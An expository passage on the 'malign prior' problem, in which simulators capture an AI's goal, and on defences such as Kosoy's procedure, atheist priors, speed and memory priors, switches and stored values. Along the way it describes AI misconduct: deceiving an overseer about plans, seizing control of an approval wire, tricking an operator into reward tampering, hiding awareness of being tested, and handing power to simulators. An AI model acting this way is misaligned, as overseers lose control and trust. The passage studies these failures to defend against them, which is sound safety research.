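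Kosoy also proposes that an AI counts as aligned if it maximises the user's expected utility *according to the user's own beliefs*. Ana may know less than the AI, but if the AI starts from her beliefs and then sees more evidence, she should expect it to do better by her own standards than she could. Identifying the right person is not enough to meet this standard. If the AI started out thinking that simulators were a million times more probable than Ana thinks they are, it could act disastrously from her point of view even while trying to serve her.

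Much of this is still informal. Kosoy has not proved the agreement conjecture or settled its assumptions. She once conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour determines its utility function, apart from differences that don't matter in the long run. According to a later note, that conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true. She doesn't yet know how an algorithm could approximate the procedure with a realistic amount of computing power.

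Kosoy has said she hopes to build a superintelligence based on COSI or a later version of it, but only after much more theoretical work and tests on smaller models. She would support a global moratorium that also applied to her own group. Without one, she doesn't promise to wait for academic agreement if other developers are about to create an unaligned superintelligence.

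## Other defences and what each leaves open

Kosoy's procedure depends on mathematics that nobody has finished. Most of the other defences are simpler, and each is meant to block one step of the argument that an AI could come to serve a simulator. The AI might never think about simulators, or assign them a low prior probability, or refuse to do what they want. Designers could also change the goal so that less depends on where the AI believes it is.

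### Keeping simulators out of the AI's thoughts

A distant superintelligence can influence an AI only through the AI's own reasoning about it. Yudkowsky therefore advises designers to keep an AI from thinking about distant superintelligences unless they intend it to be a fully autonomous superintelligence. An AI that designs batteries, for example, doesn't need to consider who might be simulating it, and a superintelligence that knows the AI never considers this has no reason to simulate it.

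The drawback is that the AI can't do some kinds of thinking. In a discussion on *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, a running collection of Kosoy's notes, one participant described the aim as a system that can design advanced nanotechnology but can't reason about decision theory or about which observer it is. Kosoy expects a full superintelligence to be easier to align than such a restricted AI, because something like her own method could apply to the superintelligence.

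Developers would also struggle to stop a capable AI from having a particular thought. The simulation argument is short and uses ordinary facts about computers, so an AI could rediscover it even if its developers had removed every mention of it from the training text. Yudkowsky hopes for safeguards that raise an alarm when the AI starts to imagine a distant superintelligence planning to influence it, but the alarm would have to detect that thought. An alarm that monitored only the AI's written output might miss it, because Heidari and colleagues found that models can apparently register internally that they are being tested without mentioning it.

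A ban on such thoughts also doesn't change the universal prior, which can favour a program that contains simulators even if the AI never thinks about them.

Kosoy uses "metacosmology" to mean a hypothetical field that would study which simple laws of physics produce universes with intelligent life, what the inhabitants would want, and what resources they would have. The result would be a probability for each detailed account of who might be simulating us. Kosoy thinks the risk from potential simulators depends on how much metacosmology an AI knows. An AI that only vaguely suspects somebody is simulating it can't work out what they want.

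She suggests that people might use the same knowledge to build an "atheist prior", which would assign simulation hypotheses a probability of zero. No evidence can raise a probability of zero, so no number of simulated copies could persuade the AI in the laboratory that it was one of them. But an AI that was in a simulation could never find out, even if the simulators told it. An AI with this prior would also have to treat every invented company in its developers' tests as real, although that is close to how Anthropic wants Claude to behave.

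Kosoy warns that such a prior might be very difficult to build. The designers would need a rule that recognises simulators in any possible program, which is also the hard part of PreDCA's filter. The research is also dangerous, because people who learn what potential simulators want become easier for those simulators to threaten. Kosoy says we would need to commit beforehand not to give in to blackmail.

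### Charging hypotheses for computation

The universal prior doesn't penalize running time, which helps the simulators because their program is extremely slow. A prior that does penalize it would remove some of this advantage. In the earlier comparison, the malign program had 780 bits and the intended one had 800. Suppose the prior adds a one-bit penalty each time a program's running time doubles, and the malign program takes 10^30 times as long as the intended one. Its penalty is then about 100 bits larger, so its 20-bit lead becomes a deficit of about 80 bits.

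A similar penalty might help with Christiano's worry that the shortest program that explains a recording of Ana's brain may contain a whole universe. In the discussion of Michael Cohen's post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Christiano mentioned an old hope, which he still found plausible, that the computationally simplest model of a closed box would be a physical model of that box. Cohen replied that his argument didn't rely on this.

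A mild penalty on computation wouldn't be enough in Ana's case. In the earlier invented figures, a model of her brain took a billion bits and a program for the universe took 800. Even if the universe program needed 10^120 steps, a penalty of one bit for each doubling of the number of steps would add only about 400 bits. The definition would need a hard limit on computation that excludes the universe program but allows the brain model.

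Cohen's post proposed an AI with a speed prior, which reduces a hypothesis's weight for each step it takes to run. The AI works in separate sessions called episodes. Christiano noticed that the prior penalised running a hypothesis but not writing it down. He supposed that the true laws of physics need at least 10^15 steps per episode. If each step reduces the weight by 0.1%, the total penalty divides their weight by about e^(10^12). A program could avoid nearly all of this penalty by calculating every prediction for the first N episodes in advance and storing them in a table, which adds only the few bits needed to specify N. He estimated that the penalty would have no effect until the number of episodes was too large for even a trillion-bit program to specify. Cohen accepted the point. He put the chance that agents inside the hypotheses would dominate this version at about one in five, which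 he agreed was very high.

Penalising computation time would also heavily penalise the real laws of physics, because ordinary computers seem to need exponentially more time to simulate quantum systems as those systems grow. One participant worried that the AI might instead favour a hypothesis containing an alien superintelligence that runs quickly and predicts our world by shortcuts. Wei Dai won the largest of Cohen's prizes for good comments by observing that simulated aliens who predict accurately could have short descriptions. Christiano won a smaller prize for a related idea, that the aliens could turn simple but slow models of the world into fast approximations. A speed prior may therefore just replace simulators who run a whole universe with quicker agents who predict it.

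### A theorem about an unambitious AI

Cohen gave up the speed prior before the work appeared in a journal. The journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), uses a prior that penalises memory use instead of computation time. It addresses an AI that seeks power over the outside world to control its own reward, not one that believes in simulators.

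One proposed defence puts a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The AI prints text, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and the AI gets nothing for the steps that remain. Because the AI maximises only the current episode's rewards, nothing it could arrange outside the room would increase them.

The AI also has to believe this. It might think that its reward is whatever number ends up in the computer's memory, and try to trick the operator into having somebody change that number later. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, this hypothesis fits the evidence as well as the true one, so the AI's preference between them depends on the prior. Cohen and colleagues allow a hypothesis unlimited memory between episodes but penalise the memory it uses during one. A hypothesis in which tampering raises the reward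 has to model what happens outside the room before it can produce the reward, and this should take extra memory. If each extra memory cell halves the prior weight, a hypothesis that needs 50 more cells starts out about 10^15 times less probable.

Their safety theorem rests on two assumptions:

1. The true environment is among the AI's hypotheses, and so is the true behaviour of a human mentor who sometimes chooses actions for it.
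2. Any sufficiently accurate hypothesis in which the AI's actions affect its reward by way of the outside world needs more memory during an episode than the true one.

They prove from these that making the charge severe enough makes it as likely as designers want that, from some episode onwards, the AI's most probable hypothesis gives it no reason to influence the outside world. They also prove that the AI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

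The theorem doesn't give a date for that episode. For the period before it, the paper offers only informal reasons for optimism, and nobody could run the algorithm. As preliminary evidence for the second assumption, Cohen and colleagues compared the sizes of small neural networks that did well on ten standard control tasks. A pendulum task described by three numbers needed a network 8 units wide, while a walking task described by 24 numbers needed one 1,600 units wide. But these are different tasks, whereas the assumption compares a room with the same room plus everything outside it. Cohen and colleagues list that comparison as a next step.

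The result doesn't carry over easily to simulators. A hypothesis that includes simulators could compute their universe between episodes, when memory use isn't counted, and then need only a model of the room during the episode. The AI's goal also doesn't refer to the people it serves. The AI aims for a high number, whether the operator or a simulator supplies it.

The design plans with its single most probable hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them, which might still help an AI with a pointer. Suppose the laboratory hypothesis has a probability of 1%, and a thousand different simulation hypotheses share the other 99% equally. An AI that averages may follow the simulators, but one that uses only the top hypothesis follows the engineers, because each simulation has less than 0.1%. Cohen thought that under averaging, simulators with a tenth or even a fiftieth of the total weight might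 be able to take over the world by acting together. Christiano doubted that dropping the average would help, since the top hypothesis might itself contain such agents. The result also depends on how finely the hypotheses are divided. If the laboratory hypothesis is split equally into a hundred versions with slightly different histories, each has only 0.01%, which is less than any of the simulations has.

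### Refusing to reward simulators

Simulators who only want influence have no reason to run simulations if the AI is certain to ignore them. If the simulations use 1 unit of resources and control of the AI is worth 1,000, the simulators gain 999 when the AI gives in and lose 1 when it refuses. In the 2025 discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, one participant suggested that an agent with a logical decision theory could protect itself by always refusing. The simulators would predict this and not run the simulations, so the agent would have less reason to think it was in one.

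Another participant objected that malign hypotheses aren't marked as malign, and that to the agent that holds them, "they're just beliefs about the way the world is". To choose an action, an agent has to predict the results, and its predictions come from the same prior that the simulators have exploited. Suspecting its beliefs wouldn't let it act independently of them, because the suspicion would itself be a belief. The first participant replied that if the agent's choice takes no account of the simulation, the probability that anyone would simulate it for influence is zero. The critic couldn't see what "taking no account" of it would mean. If an agent can't inspect its own model of the world, and the model suddenly predicts a terrible outcome for almost every action, the agent doesn't know that there is a simulator to refuse.

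The objection seems right about an agent like that. It is less convincing about an AI that has reasoned in words that a simulator probably exists and wants a certain machine built, because this AI can identify what it is supposed to refuse. Even then, refusal helps only against simulators who want influence and can predict the AI's policy. Someone who simulates early AIs to study history would keep doing so even if the AIs refused, and the AI might still conclude that it was in one of those simulations.

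A pointer gives an AI less reason to refuse a simulator's demands. Nelson's rogue AI aims to finish a calculation, and those demands get in the way. An AI whose goal is to serve "the beings who built this AI", and which thinks simulators built it, has no separate goal to protect from them. The designers would have to write the refusal into the goal, for example by excluding anyone who runs simulations to influence AIs elsewhere, but the AI would then have to judge the motives of beings it has never met.

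Participants also discussed whether an agent that considers only what its actions cause would be safer, since it would serve only the universe it believed it was in. One replied that such an agent will obey if 99.9% of the agents with its evidence are in simulations that reward obedience. It could learn from broken promises, but the simulators might first ask it to do something irreversible, such as hand over all its power.

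### An input that beliefs can't override

Yudkowsky also warns against designs in which the AI's beliefs about its environment are enough to cause a catastrophe. He would add a check that depends on something the AI senses directly. For instance, Ana might wire a switch to the AI and let it carry out a plan only while the switch reads 1. A distant superintelligence could make the AI 99.9% sure that simulators built it, but couldn't turn on the switch in Ana's laboratory. The AI might still want to serve the simulators, but it would need Ana's permission to act.

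The rule has to refer to the input itself. A rule such as "act only while the people who built this AI approve" contains another pointer, and the AI could decide that the simulators approve. "Act only while this input reads 1" means the same thing whoever the AI believes is setting the input.

This check relies on Ana to read the plans, which slows the AI down, and she may not understand them. If the AI can't carry out a plan until she permits it, she is protected even when she does nothing, whereas a switch that stops the AI helps only if she notices the danger in time.

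The check doesn't repair the AI's goal, so a captured AI would have a reason to mislead Ana about its plans or to get control of the wire. Cohen and colleagues' sealed room has a similar weakness. The AI's rewards are supposed to be final when the door opens, but they are still numbers in a computer's memory that somebody could change. Ordinary outsiders can also defeat the check by getting into the laboratory and turning on the switch.

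### Adding detail to the description

Designers could make the pointer more specific. Instead of "the beings who built this AI", they might write "the members of *Homo sapiens*, including Ana Ruiz, who founded this company and trained this AI in its Lisbon office". This excludes earlier AI models, outsiders who take over a channel, and simulators who don't claim to be Ana. It may also exclude people who ought to count, such as an engineer who joins next year.

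The extra detail doesn't exclude a faithful simulation. A simulator that has given a copy of the AI the same evidence has already reproduced everything about Ana that the AI could check, including her name, her anatomy and the company's records. The simulated Ana fits the description as well as the real one. The simulators don't need to fit it themselves, because they can decide what the simulated Ana wants.

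A detail that the AI *can't* check may be a stronger defence. Suppose the engineers write "the unsimulated humans who built this AI", and tell the AI to ignore any hypothesis in which nobody fits that description. The simulated Ana no longer qualifies, so the AI acts on the laboratory hypothesis even if it gives that hypothesis a probability of only 0.001. But the AI needs a reliable way to tell which hypotheses contain simulated people, just as it would with an atheist prior. If it became certain that it was in a simulation, it would have nobody to serve.

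### Acting only where the possible referents agree

An AI that isn't sure whom it serves could take only actions that every party it might serve prefers to its doing nothing. Simulators then gain no extra influence by making themselves more probable, because the engineers can veto an action even if the AI assigns only a 0.001 probability to serving them. Coherent extrapolated volition is similar in that the AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

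If the AI needs approval from everyone who might be the referent, the simulators get a veto too. Suppose each candidate approves of a useful action with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. Ten candidates all approve about 35% of the time, and fifty about 0.5% of the time, so with many candidates the AI does almost nothing. A party that only wants to stop the AI can do so by becoming a candidate. Inaction can itself be harmful if people depend on the AI in an emergency.

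Designers might try to prevent this paralysis by having the AI ignore unlikely referents, such as those with a probability below 1%. If the AI is 99.9% sure it is in a simulation, this rule removes the engineers and leaves the simulators in charge. A better version might require the approval of a particular group whatever its probability, but the designers would need a way to identify that group under every hypothesis.

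### Storing values instead of pointing

If the AI's goal contains values instead of a pointer to the people it serves, there is no description that outsiders could fit or referent that simulators could replace. Simulators could still try to bribe the AI, but they would have to make a very large offer if it had ordinary human values. The protection is weaker if a simulator can easily satisfy the AI's goal, as it can with the fixed goal of Nelson's rogue AI.

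The designers give up the ability to correct a mistake later or to have the AI adapt when people change their minds, which was the main reason for using a pointer.

Engineers could store the values in the AI and instruct it to accept corrections from them. But the AI would have to identify "the engineers" from a description, and anyone it mistook for them could replace all the stored values at once. Using a secret key instead would avoid relying on a description, but the AI would then obey anyone who stole the key, and a simulator who copied the laboratory would have copied the key too. A safer compromise might be to let the engineers stop the AI but not give it new values. An impostor could then shut the AI down but couldn't direct it, though the engineers would have to build a replacement whenever they wanted a different goal.

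The table compares the defences against the two ways of capturing a definition.

| Defence | If someone changes who fits the description | If someone changes what the AI believes about its world | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not modelling distant superintelligences | No help | Works while the AI keeps to the restriction | The AI may reach the idea by itself |
| Atheist prior | No help | Works if it removes nearly all simulation hypotheses | Nobody knows how to build it |
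| Charging for time or memory | No help | Weakens hypotheses that need a lot of computation | Fast agents and answers prepared in advance |
| Refusing to reward simulators | No help | Removes the motive of simulators who predict the refusal | The AI may not recognise what to refuse |
| Direct-input check | Limits the harm unless outsiders reach the switch | Limits the harm whatever the AI believes | The goal stays captured, and people must judge each plan |
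| More detail in the description | Excludes outsiders who lack the details | Excludes rough simulations but not faithful ones | Simulators choose what the simulated engineers want |
| Acting only on agreement | Newcomers can block the AI but not direct it | Simulators can block the AI but not direct it | Paralysis, or a cut-off that removes the engineers |
| Stored values | Works, since there is no description to fit | Works except against very large offers or easily satisfied values | Mistakes become permanent unless a pointer returns |
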